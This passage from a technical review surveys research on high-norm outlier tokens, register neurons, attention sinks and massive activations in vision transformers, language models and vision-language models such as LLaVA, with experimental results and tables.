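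The output vectors of these neurons have unusually large entries in the same few dimensions. Neurons that add such fixed vectors would give outliers a shared direction regardless of the image. Wang and colleagues observed such a direction in DINOv2-g, but nobody has traced it to neurons like these in that model.

### Moving outliers and adding test-time registers

A neuron could be active at outliers without causing them, so Jiang and colleagues tested for causation. They took each register neuron's highest activation in an image, copied it to a randomly chosen patch and set the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch became an outlier and drew attention from [CLS], while the norms of the other patches stayed low. The team could also use this method to arrange outliers in the shape of a heart.

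The same procedure with randomly selected neurons had little effect, even when the team copied the high activations of register neurons into them. The effect therefore depends on the particular vectors that register neurons add, not only on the size of the activation.

The team also moved the outliers off the image by appending one extra token, filled with zeros, and copying the register neurons' activations there. This test-time register absorbed the high norms and left no outliers in the patches, and the attention maps looked as clean as those of a model trained with registers. The register's starting values and the number of registers made little difference. In DINOv2-L, the total contribution of five registers to the other tokens in the last attention layer had a cosine similarity of 0.985 with that of a single register.

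Trained registers do somewhat more. When the team merged DINOv2-L's four trained registers into one artificial token by keeping the largest entry in each dimension, the similarity was only 0.834. Most of the registers' effect seems to come from holding a few large values, but nobody has explained the rest.

Test-time registers left OpenCLIP's zero-shot classification accuracy unchanged, at 71.3% for the base model and 76.4% for the large one. In zero-shot classification, the model picks the class name whose text vector best matches the image. This is a stricter test than a linear probe, because no newly trained classifier can compensate for a shift in the output.

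Editing the finished DINOv2-L model raised its LOST score on VOC 2007 from 32.2 to 53.8, close to the 56.2 of the released version with trained registers. Editing OpenCLIP moved its score from 30.8 to 30.9. Retraining also produced a large gain for DINOv2 and none for OpenCLIP, so the DINOv2 gain is unlikely to have come from a lucky training run.

### Why removing outliers can harm the model

Removing the outliers without providing another place for the high norms can make the model much less accurate. When Jiang and colleagues did this in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 by setting the register neurons to zero, zero-shot accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%.

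They then kept the neurons at zero and added a fixed key *k′* and a fixed value *v′* to every attention head:

$$o_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}\, v_j + e^{q_i \cdot k'/\sqrt{d}}\, v'}{\sum_j e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}} + e^{q_i \cdot k'/\sqrt{d}}}$$

The two vectors were the average key and value of a test-time register over 1,000 images, so they contained no information specific to the image being processed. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, and no high-norm tokens remained in any layer.

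Probes can recover an image's class from an outlier, but OpenCLIP classified images just as well when a constant replaced the outlier. This is the best evidence so far that the probe results don't describe how the model works. The model needed a token to receive attention, and perhaps a fixed vector to add. Of the roles that Darcet and colleagues proposed for these tokens, storing global information is well supported, but retrieving it appears unnecessary, at least for zero-shot classification in this encoder.

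Fesser and colleagues intervened on two kinds of attention sink. The first kind does almost nothing, and setting its value vector to zero, or replacing it with another sink's, had little effect on the final patch tokens. Giving it an ordinary token's value was disruptive, and so was removing the attention it received, since that attention must then go to tokens that do contribute. The second kind adds a shared vector to every token, and setting its values to zero did change the output. A constant key and value could replace either kind. They also found both kinds in models with registers, and conclude that registers relocate this computation without eliminating it.

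One result fits less well with the idea that constants can replace registers. Varma and colleagues replaced registers with their average in a DINOv2-small trained with four registers. Replacing one barely changed the model's representation, but replacing a second lowered its cosine similarity to the original by about 0.5, and bright spots returned to the attention maps. If constants were enough, an average should have been harmless, and Parodi and colleagues found that using registers from another image did almost no harm. The averaging may have produced a vector that no longer worked as a sink.

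In a related test, Varma and colleagues found that removing the five most active learned features from the registers lowered similarity by 48%, while removing the five least active lowered it by 47%. This small difference again suggests that the registers' specific content matters less than their presence.

That content is real, though, and a network can be trained to use it. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) trained decoders to rebuild images from the tokens of DINOv2 and DINOv3. From four registers alone, a decoder recovered some of the colour and texture but lost most of the objects and their layout. When they combined an image's patch tokens with the registers from a recoloured version, the average colour of the rebuilt image shifted toward that of the recoloured version. Adding registers to the full set of patch tokens reduced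 the pixel error by only about 3%, so the patches already supplied nearly everything the decoder could use.

These reconstructions also limit what "global information" can mean. A register can contain enough information to identify an image's class but not enough to reconstruct the image, so it would be wrong to explain the register as a compressed copy of the scene.

### Covering misleading text with outliers

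Jiang and colleagues also used register neurons to find out what happens to a patch's own content when its token becomes an outlier. CLIP often misclassifies an image because of words written in it. For example, it may classify a mug with "pizza" written on it as a pizza. The team tested OpenAI's CLIP, using register neurons found in that model, on RTA-100, a dataset of about 1,000 images in which each object carries the name of a wrong class.

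The team used a text detector to locate the largest piece of writing in each image, then moved the outliers onto the patches that the writing covered. The share of images that CLIP assigned to the class named by the writing fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Painting over the writing with the average colour of that region reduced the share to 7.6%, but this erased about 10% of the image, while moving the outliers changed the activations of about 0.02% of the neurons.

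If the content of those patches had moved to other tokens, CLIP could presumably still have recognized the words. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the information at an outlier's position is lost from the computation. Their experiment is stronger evidence of this loss than a failed position or pixel probe, because the model's answers changed.

This means that the brightest patch in an attention map can be one whose content the model has stopped using. In this intervention, the outlier suppressed the written word, but someone who saw a bright spot there would naturally conclude that the word drove the answer.

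It is less certain how far this extends to naturally occurring outliers, which usually fall on plain background, where there is little content to lose. Timing may also matter, because the team intervened early in the network, before the words had much chance to influence other tokens. In DINOv2-L, outliers appear only around layer 17 of 24, after a patch's content has had many layers to spread. The patch's own token may therefore lose that content only after the rest of the network has used it.

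### Tests on other encoders and repair by fine-tuning

Jiang and colleagues did most of their analysis on OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv2-L. They used OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 for some accuracy tests and OpenAI's CLIP for the written text. They also added a test-time register to the encoder of a LLaVA model. They did not try less common encoders.

*Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to SigLIP 2, an encoder without trained registers that many recent vision-language models use. In the So400 version, the outliers formed two separate groups by norm. One pass of the algorithm removed only the more extreme group and left many outliers in place, so the researchers searched for register neurons again and then treated both groups together.

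Wu and colleagues judged the result by training image generators on the encoder's tokens. They scored the images with FID, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones (lower is better). With a test-time register, FID fell from 5.89 to 4.63 for the base version of SigLIP 2. For So400, it fell from 7.04 to 6.66 after one pass and to 6.48 after two.

Excluding the highest-norm tokens from the generator's training loss worsened FID slightly, from 5.89 to 6.06. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that missing local content causes the problem more than the extreme values themselves do. Image quality is an indirect measure of local content, but the result agrees with the written-text experiment.

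Brief further training can also remove outliers. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2-g on 30,000 images for about six hours on one graphics processor. Their method pulls each defective token toward a weighted average of its neighbours. To protect what the network had already learned, they updated only the ten layers before the first defective one, and in those layers only the singular values of the weight matrices (the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions).

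The repaired model kept its classification performance without any register. This is compatible with the loss that Jiang and colleagues saw when they zeroed the neurons, because their network was frozen and could not adapt, while DINOv2-g was fine-tuned and could learn to work without outliers. On Potsdam-3, a set of aerial photographs, a segmentation method that needs no labels scored 70.3 with the repaired features, 67.0 with the original ones and 61.0 with those of the version trained with registers. Cleaner features evidently do not help in every task, since the version trained with registers did worse here than the original.

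### What still needs explaining

Identifying register neurons shows which component writes the high norm into a token, but not what makes these neurons active at one plain patch and not at the next, or why training produces them. Jiang and colleagues say they did not examine the possible roles of attention layers and position encodings. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (2025) reports that position embeddings alone cannot fully account for the artifacts.

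Wang and colleagues offer a partial account of the growth in norm. They approximated each layer of DINOv2-g by a matrix *E* and multiplied the matrices up to layer *i*:

$$G_i = E_i E_{i-1} \cdots E_0$$

Such a product stretches vectors most in one direction, and from about layer 20 that direction was very close to the outliers' direction. When the researchers capped the singular values of the weights, the outliers shrank. The approximation assumes the network has only one input token, so it can predict an outlier's direction but not which patches will become outliers.

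Shi and colleagues look for the cause in the training objective. An image-level label does not indicate which patches matter, and unrestricted attention lets information about the object spread into the background patches, which are far more numerous. When they limited attention to small windows in every layer of a small vision transformer, the patch most similar to [CLS] fell on the object in 59.8% of images, up from 50.1%. Classification accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%, so the spreading is apparently useful to the model.

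They also trained encoders that build the image summary from a selected subset of patch values. In CLIP, this removed the high norms, and the share of images in which the most similar patch lay on the object rose from 39.8% to 50.1%. Registers also removed the high norms, but left that share at 37.6% in OpenCLIP. These results support their view that high norms are a symptom of the spreading, though changing the summary could also affect the norms in some other way.

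The starting weights also affect the outliers. *Procedural Core* (2026) describes an initialisation that reduced the share of tokens above a high-norm cutoff from 2.20% to 1.39%, and the peak share of attention they received from 50.4% to 17.7%. Shuffling its value and output weights brought back the usual behaviour, while shuffling the query and key weights did not. This suggests that the outliers depend more on the vectors that attention adds to tokens than on how attention chooses among them. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, saw the norms jump in a feed-forward layer. The two findings could both be right if attention prepares the tokens on which the register neurons later become active, but no experiment has yet traced that sequence.

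## What activation measurements show in language models

Language models also have high-norm tokens, most commonly the first token of the text. The causal mask lets that token attend only to itself, so it cannot summarise the rest of the text, yet many heads give it most of their attention. Research on language models offers a different explanation, in which such tokens supply a constant that the model needs whatever the input is.

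### What happens when a model loses its first tokens

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, wanted to run language models on endless text, such as a day-long chat. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and keeping only the most recent ones saves memory. When the team kept only the last 1,024 tokens while running Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book, perplexity rose to 5,158. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and a value of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. When the team kept the first four tokens and the last 1,020, perplexity was 5.40.

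The attention maps of Llama-2-7B suggested why. Above the two lowest layers, heads attended heavily to the first token regardless of its relevance. The team named such tokens attention sinks. Deleting a sink does damage because the remaining weights must still sum to one. If a sink holds 90% of a head's weight, deleting it makes every other weight ten times as large.

The content of the sink tokens hardly matters. Replacing the first four tokens of the book with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, nearly as good as with the original tokens. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted the heads whose average attention to the first token exceeded 0.3. In LLaMA-3-8B, 99% of heads passed this threshold on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens.

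### Why a near-zero value is useful

An attention head's weights must sum to one, so a head with no useful information to add can put them on a token whose value vector is nearly zero.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the special token that marks the beginning of the text. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the beginning-of-text token has the shortest, so the head makes a large update when it attends to the apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

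In principle, a head could also produce a zero output by attending to several tokens whose values cancel. Fesser and colleagues proved that this is hardly possible once one token dominates. Suppose that a head gives a sink *s* at least 1 − ε of its weight, and that its output is no longer than δ. Then the sink's value vector satisfies

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

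where *V*<sub>max</sub> is the length of the longest value vector. With 95% of the weight on the sink and an output of exactly zero, the sink's value can be at most about 5% as long as the longest one. When they trained a single head to output zero for some random tokens and copy the others, it learned a sink with a near-zero value in the runs they tested, and did not rely on cancellation.

Gu and colleagues found the same combination in LLaMA-3-8B, where the first token has a far longer vector than the others but unusually short keys and values. A short key would normally attract little attention, since the attention score is the product of the query's length, the key's length and the cosine of the angle between them. The first token still attracts attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as most queries. The key therefore works like a bias, a fixed amount added to the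 score of one position.

To test this, the researchers trained models of about 60 million parameters with different attention designs. In the standard model, 18.2% of heads had a sink at the first token. When they added a learnable key to each head, with its value fixed at zero, 73.3% of heads had a sink at the new key and none had one at the first token. The model predicted text as well as before. Adding only a learnable value changed almost nothing. When they paired the extra key with a long fixed value, the sink returned to the first token in many heads, presumably because attending to the extra key added an unneeded vector.

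They also replaced softmax with a sigmoid that scores each token independently, so a head's weights no longer had to sum to one. The share of heads with a sink fell to 0.4%, but it rose to 30.2% when they kept the sigmoid and restored the sum-to-one rule. In a model with a billion parameters, replacing softmax this way reduced the share from 45.1% to 2.5% and slightly worsened the prediction loss, from 3.07 to 3.10. These comparisons are strong evidence that the sum-to-one rule is at least part of what causes sinks.

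### Massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B

A sink token's enormous norm comes from very few entries in its vector. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as an entry whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. When LLaMA-2-7B processes a short sentence, the token vectors at a given layer have about 40,000 entries in total, and at most four of them are massive. The largest is around 2,600, while the median is 0.2.

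These activations always occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533 of the token's 4,096. They appear at the first token and at the first period or line break. LLaMA-2-13B has them in dimensions 2100 and 4743, and only at the first token. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model loses little by storing such values at periods and line breaks because these tokens mean little by themselves, much like redundant patches in an image.

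In LLaMA-2-7B, massive activations appear suddenly in layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that they emerge within a single layer and then keep a stable direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces them to one entry in the input of a particular feed-forward network, which outputs massive activations when that entry is extreme enough. The register neurons in OpenCLIP are also in a feed-forward part of the model and give tokens high norms, though the team needed about ten neurons there.

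### Setting the activations to zero or to their average

Sun and colleagues then edited the massive activations once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run normally. In separate tests, they set the activations to zero or to their average over 100 texts. Accuracy is the mean over five question sets that the model answered without examples.

| Model and measure | Original | Set to zero | Set to average |
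|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, perplexity on WikiText | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, accuracy (%) | 68.95 | 36.75 | 68.94 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, perplexity on WikiText | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy (%) | 71.94 | 37.50 | 71.92 |

Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. The model therefore depends on the massive activations being present, but not on the small differences in their values between texts.

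This test changes only two of the 4,096 entries in a token's vector. It doesn't rule out that the remaining entries carry information, but normalisation leaves them with little influence. LLaMA-2 divides each entry by the root mean square of the whole vector and multiplies it by a learned gain *g*:

$$\bar{x}_k = g_k \, \frac{x_k}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{m=1}^{d} x_m^2}}$$

A single activation of 2,600 among 4,096 entries makes the normalisation denominator at least 41. An ordinary entry of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.005 before the gain, so the massive activations determine almost the whole normalised vector. Sun and colleagues found that this makes the normalised vectors of different sink tokens extremely similar. In DINOv2-g, the part of the outliers that differs between images is about a tenth of their length, so it keeps more influence after normalisation.

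The team also split each token's attention output into the part that comes from the set *C* of tokens with massive activations and the part that comes from all others:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \in C} \alpha_{ij} v_j + \sum_{j \notin C} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

In LLaMA-2-7B, the part from *C* was nearly identical for every later token in a sentence, and within a given layer it hardly changed between sentences. In effect, attention adds a constant vector, although its design has no such term.

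This account differs slightly from the idea that sinks let a head do nothing, because a constant vector need not be zero. But in both accounts, the sink's contribution does not depend on the input.

If models build this constant because attention lacks one, supplying it directly should make the massive activations unnecessary. Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with a learnable extra key and value in every head, the same addition that Jiang and colleagues later made to OpenCLIP. The model performed as well as a standard GPT-2 and had no massive activations. The massive activations persisted when the extra key and value were both fixed at zero. Gu and colleagues removed the first-token sink with a learnable key and a zero value, so the key seems to be the part that must be learnable.

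### Sinks as a limit on mixing

Barbero and colleagues ask how a model benefits when so many of its heads do so little. Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and over many layers this can make their vectors too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to a sink mixes less, so the researchers expected stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts.

Researchers trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same amount of text, cut into pieces of different lengths. Attention sinks were almost absent in models trained on pieces of 128 tokens and became more common as the pieces got longer, while the prediction loss stayed about the same. In the LLaMA 3.1 family, the share of attention heads whose average attention to the first token was above 0.8 was 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion.

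Gu and colleagues compared five model families and found a clear increase with size only in Pythia. Their lower cutoff of 0.3 may have hidden a trend in some of the others, since nearly every head in LLaMA-3-8B passes it.

Barbero and colleagues also changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread to other tokens. It spread much further when they removed the beginning-of-text token. This is weaker evidence, because removing that token can break a model that was always trained with it. In one of their own small models, trained with the token always first, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the extra spread in Gemma may come from such damage.

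### Fixing the registers of a vision transformer

Sun and colleagues also found massive activations in the large versions of CLIP and DINOv2, but not in the masked autoencoder of the same size. As in language models, these activations occupy fixed dimensions, though they fall on different patches in different images. In CLIP, setting the two largest activations to zero considerably reduced ImageNet accuracy, while setting them to their averages had a negligible effect.

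The team's test on registers goes further because it replaces whole vectors. In DINOv2 models trained with four registers, they replaced every register after every layer with its average over 10,000 ImageNet images, so the registers could no longer collect or pass on information about the particular image.

| DINOv2 with registers | ImageNet accuracy, original (%) | With registers fixed at their averages (%) |
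|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.9 | 81.7 |
| Base | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| Large | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| Giant | 87.0 | 87.0 |

Masked autoencoders have one extra token that can serve as a register, and fixing it at its average value left accuracy unchanged in all three model sizes. Sun and colleagues conclude that registers act as learned biases, as an alternative to Darcet and colleagues' view that registers gather information about the whole image.

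The result for the small DINOv2 seems to conflict with the experiment by Varma and colleagues, in which averaging two registers greatly changed that model's representation. Both results can be true, because Sun and colleagues measured only classification accuracy, and a representation can change in many ways without changing which class scores highest. Their test also did not cover tasks that need finer detail, such as segmenting an image or describing it.

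### What each account explains

The constant-bias account explains why fixed registers work, why registers from another image do almost no harm, and why OpenCLIP keeps its accuracy when a constant key and value replace its outliers. It is also consistent with DINOv2-g's outliers pointing in nearly the same direction. It does not explain why a linear probe can identify an aircraft from a single outlier, or why decoders can recover some of an image's colour from its registers, because both results require information that varies with the image.

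The global-information account explains the probe and decoder results but does not predict that constants can replace the tokens. The two accounts are compatible if the model depends on the constant part of these tokens and hardly uses the image-dependent part for classification.

A sink can also pass on information in principle. Fesser and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to copy the content of one random token to all the others, and it learned to do so through a sink with a value vector of ordinary length. In trained vision transformers, however, replacing the value vectors of such sinks with an average one or one from another image changed the final patch tokens much less than replacing them with an ordinary token's. These sinks therefore apparently add mostly the same information for every image.

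### The debate in 2026

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies and treats most of the proposed explanations as complementary. In its account, sinks arise because of the sum-to-one rule, extreme weights and activations produce them numerically, and they function as a constant bias. The review cites experiments with gates, which let a head scale down its output directly. In one model, a gate reduced the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%.

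The survey also lists what remains unclear, including how sinks develop during training and why their value vectors shrink. It counts a token as a sink only if the token receives a lot of attention and carries little information. We therefore cannot use its conclusions about sinks to determine whether a particular high-attention image token is informative.

Some researchers think sinks play a more active role. *Attention Sinks* (Zhang and Khan, 2025) proposes that a sink marks the tokens that attend to it by adding a shared component to them, which deeper layers can use. Even a constant vector could convey information, because only some tokens receive it. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a similar split between researchers who see the sink as an empty position and those who see it as a place where the model stores information.

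The mechanism also varies between models. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, identified three components that together produce the sink in GPT-2-style models, but models lacking any one of them still develop sinks. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps, the sinks move between steps and masking the strongest ones reduces performance only slightly.

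A sink in a language model therefore need not summarise its input. A sink at the first token cannot do so, because it has no earlier text to attend to. A sink at a period or line break can attend to the text before it, so it could hold a partial summary. In LLaMA-2-7B, however, the vector that these sinks add to other tokens barely depends on the text.

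## Tracing high-norm tokens from the encoder into the language model

LLaVA-1.5-7B's encoder, CLIP, produces a few image tokens with extreme norms, and its language model, a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, has massive activations at the first token of the text. The encoder's outliers are the obvious possible cause when the language model's attention to the image has bright spots on irrelevant patches. But the language model might also turn ordinary image tokens into attention sinks, in which case repairing the encoder would not remove the bright spots.

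### Recognising visual sinks by the text sink's dimensions

The irrelevant bright patches in LLaVA-1.5-7B stay in the same places for different words, so Kang and colleagues suspected that something in the image tokens themselves attracted the attention. They compared the token vectors and found that tokens on irrelevant bright patches, unlike those on relevant bright patches, had extreme values in dimensions 1415 and 2533, where the text sink also has its massive activations.

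The team turned this into a rule. The sink dimension value of a token *x* with *D* entries is

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \mathcal{D}_{sink}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{m=1}^{D} x_m^2}}$$

where the set of sink dimensions depends on the language model and is {1415, 2533} for LLaMA-2-7B. An image token counts as a visual sink in a layer if the vector entering that layer has a value of at least 20. The team placed the threshold between two groups that they saw when they plotted this value against attention.

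With 4,096 entries per vector, a value of 20 means that one entry accounts for 400/4,096, or about 10%, of the squared norm. Doubling every entry would leave the value unchanged, because the formula divides by the token's root mean square. The rule therefore detects a spike in particular dimensions, whatever the token's norm, and would miss an encoder outlier whose norm is spread over many dimensions.

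The rule does not use attention weights either, so it also picks out some tokens that receive little attention. LLaVA's image tokens do not depend on the question, so their sink dimension values do not depend on it either, which helps explain why the bright spots stay in place.

### Two kinds of sink in LLaVA

In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared each image token's norm in LLaVA-1.5-7B's encoder with the attention it received while the language model generated its answer, using 300 image-question pairs. Most tokens had a norm below 60. Three to five per image had a norm above 100, and these received about seven times as much attention as the others. This count is close to the three outliers per image that Neo and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5 with a different cutoff.

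A high norm alone cannot produce this effect, because the language model rescales every token before computing keys. The outliers must also point in a direction that many attention heads respond to. Luo and colleagues note that nothing in the architecture forces this.

They then compared these encoder-born sinks with language-model-born sinks, identified with the rule from Kang and colleagues. In the language model's second-to-last layer, encoder-born sinks had high values in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, regardless of the image or prompt. None of these is a sink dimension of the original language model, and the high values there appeared only after multimodal training. Over 1,000 image-question pairs, the average attention per token was 1.13% for encoder-born sinks, 1.27% for language-model-born sinks and 0.15% for other image tokens.

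If an image has about four sinks that arise in the encoder and seven that arise in the language model, these averages add up to roughly 100% over the 576 image tokens. They are therefore probably shares of the attention on the image, and the sinks would hold about 13% of it. That is enough to put several bright spots on a map, although ordinary tokens together receive most of the attention.

Luo and colleagues warn that earlier work may have mixed up the effects of the two kinds of token. Their results suggest the overlap is small in LLaVA-1.5-7B, since the rule from Kang and colleagues checks only dimensions 1415 and 2533. The risk is greater in models where both kinds have spikes in the same dimensions.

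### What happens in the projector and the first layers

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Sinks Help or Hurt*, traced both kinds through LLaVA-1.5-7B on 300 images. In CLIP's second-to-last layer, whose output goes to the projector, outliers spike in dimension 650. Their values there are above about 70, while other tokens' are below about 50, so a cutoff of 60 separates them cleanly. With this cutoff, they found an average of 2.6 encoder-born sinks per image.

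The spike disappears in the projector, which has no residual connection and so replaces the encoder's entries with new mixtures of them. The outliers enter the language model with raised values across many dimensions. Luo and colleagues found peaks in three dimensions near the end of the language model, so its layers may concentrate the values again.

Sinks that form in the language model look like ordinary tokens at the encoder's output. Early feed-forward layers of the language model then write spikes into dimensions 1415 and 2533, and the residual stream preserves them. About seven of these sinks appear per image in layer 2, and the number stays roughly constant through the last layer. The text sink forms in the same way. Choi and colleagues found that the last token of the prompt attended more to both kinds of visual sink than to ordinary image tokens.

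The name "language-model-born" is slightly misleading, though. The language model produces the spike, but the encoder and projector seem to help determine which tokens get it. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, found that these tokens already have a cosine similarity above 0.95 between different images when they enter the language model. After the feed-forward part of the second layer, they point in almost the same direction as the text sink.

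The two origins are even harder to separate in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which combines the SigLIP encoder with the language model Qwen2. Choi and colleagues identified encoder-born sinks by a spike in SigLIP's dimension 1076. The tokens that later became language-model-born sinks lacked this spike, but they had raised values in other dimensions, such as 192 and 833, and entered the language model with above-average norms. By layer 4, the language model had given both kinds massive activations in dimension 458, which is one of Qwen2's sink dimensions. A rule that checks only those dimensions could not tell the two kinds apart in this model.

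### Information about the image in both kinds of sink

Linear probes could predict an image's class from an outlier token in the encoder, whereas the sinks of a pure language model seem to pass on almost nothing specific to the input. Choi and colleagues tested which of these the visual sinks inside LLaVA-1.5-7B resemble. They trained probes on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with simple objects, to predict the number of objects, the size of the largest one, and which colours and shapes were present. In each layer, they averaged the vectors of each kind of sink and compared these averages with the average of five random ordinary tokens.

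Probes were more accurate on both kinds of sink than on ordinary tokens, especially in the early and middle layers. The gap was widest for counting, which depends on the whole scene. For colours and shapes, ordinary tokens gradually caught up in deeper layers. Accuracy on the sinks stayed level or rose with depth, so the language model's layers did not erase the information. Sinks that arise in the language model therefore contain information about the image, even though they form like text sinks.

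Fan and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about sinks that originate in the encoder. They averaged the outliers within each of 1,000 images and found that these averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99 between images. They interpret this as redundancy that does not depend on the input. But as with the outliers in DINOv2-g, such a similarity still allows a smaller component to vary with the image, here up to about 14% of the vector's length. Neither measurement shows whether the language model uses that component.

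### A test-time register in LLaVA's encoder

The link between encoder norm and later attention is only a correlation. Jiang and colleagues tested it by intervening in LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, which combines a large CLIP encoder with a Llama 3 language model. They identified 100 register neurons among the encoder's roughly 100,000 and moved their activations from the image patches to a test-time register. They did not pass this register to the language model, so the model received patch tokens without the outliers.

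The team then averaged the language model's attention from the answer token to the image over all layers and heads. In the original model, this map had bright spots at the positions of the encoder's outliers. Adding the test-time register removed these spots. For a question about the man closest to the camera, the cleaned map showed that the model attended to the wrong place.

The register changed the map a great deal, but the average score over eight benchmarks was 46.2 both with and without it, and no single score changed by more than 0.8 points.

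Because the researchers altered only the encoder, this is the most direct evidence that its outliers can cause bright spots in the language model. The evidence covers only one model and a few published maps. The researchers did not score how well the maps matched the relevant objects or count the sinks that originate in the language model. Some of these sinks may have remained in particular heads, but averaging over all layers and heads would make them hard to see.

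### Conflicting results on encoder outliers

Fan and colleagues report that the language model largely disregards encoder outliers and does not give them high attention. But Luo and colleagues and Choi and colleagues both measured raised attention to encoder outliers in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their result is safer to rely on for this model because the two groups agreed despite selecting the outliers in different ways.

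Part of the conflict may come from the groups selecting tokens at different layers. Fan and colleagues selected tokens whose norm exceeded 75 in CLIP's last layer, whereas Choi and colleagues selected them in the second-to-last layer, whose output LLaVA uses. The groups could therefore have studied partly different tokens.

"Disregard" can also mean that the sinks have little effect on the answer, regardless of their attention weights. When Fan and colleagues removed both kinds of sink before the language model, its scores did not fall. The sinks could still receive high attention if their value vectors are short.

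### One encoder with two language models

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, compared ten newer models and concluded that visual sinks come from the language model. They used V\*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large images, which marks the relevant object with a box. They measured how much attention the question's tokens gave to each image token, averaged over heads. They counted an image token as a visual sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if the attention on the image were spread evenly.

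The table gives each model's results at its peak layer, the layer where sinks receive the largest share of that attention, excluding the first quarter of the language model's layers.

| Model | Language model | Sinks per image | Share of image attention, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 3.9 | 66 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3 | 4.9 | 73 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3 | 2.7 | 12 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 1.5 | 24 |
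| InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3 | 1.0 | 8 |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral | 1.0 | 76 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4 | 4.4 | 63 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4 | 2.7 | 66 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Gemma-4 | 2.6 | 81 |

InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder but have different language models, and sinks take 2% of the image attention in one and 24% in the other. The gap also appeared on two sets of high-resolution photographs (7% against 41%, and 4% against 28%). Such a large difference between models with the same encoder suggests that encoder outliers alone are not enough to produce strong sinks.

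The comparison does not fully isolate the language model. The two models are separate releases whose training may differ in other ways. Zhang and colleagues also ran InternVL3.5 with its own system prompt for reasoning, and they say the numbers depend on that prompt. Size also matters, since both 2B models have a Qwen3 language model but fell below the 15% share that the researchers required to call a model sink-bearing. Even InternVL3-8B shows the effect faintly, with an occasional token that receives about 93 times an equal share.

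Gemma-4 has sinks for a different reason. Most of its layers use a sliding window, which lets a token attend only to a limited number of preceding text and image tokens. When a large image separates the question from the text sink, the question's tokens cannot attend to the text sink, and a few image tokens act as sinks instead. When the researchers shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted inside the window, the image's share of the question's attention in these layers fell from 51–60% to 14–19%, while the share going to text before the image rose from zero to 37–49%. Shrinking the image also removed detail, so the test does not isolate the effect of the window, but the large shift back to text supports their explanation.

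These substitute sinks have value vectors of ordinary size, and they supply most of the attention output in the sliding-window layers where they are strongest. In the models that have sinks but no sliding window, the visual sinks had very short value vectors. The same kind of bright spot can therefore mark a token that contributes a lot in Gemma-4 and almost nothing in Qwen3-VL.

Pixtral has a single strong sink that stays at the same grid position in nearly every layer. CLIP's outliers tend to fall on plain patches, whose positions depend on the image. An auditor could therefore compare several images to see whether a bright spot moves with their content.

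### Which measurements detect the sinks

Zhang and colleagues also tested six ways to tell sinks from other image tokens without using attention weights. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that the method ranks a random sink above a random non-sink image token. AUC is given here as a percentage, so 50 is chance. The table covers the seven models that have sinks.

| Measurement inside the language model | Mean AUC | Worst AUC |
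|---|---|---|
| High norm | 80.1 | 25.0 |
| Short value vector | 72.0 | 8.0 |
| Short key | 77.4 | 49.0 |
| Similar attention score for every question token | 78.4 | 65.0 |
| Key similar to the text sink's key | 99.0 | 94.0 |
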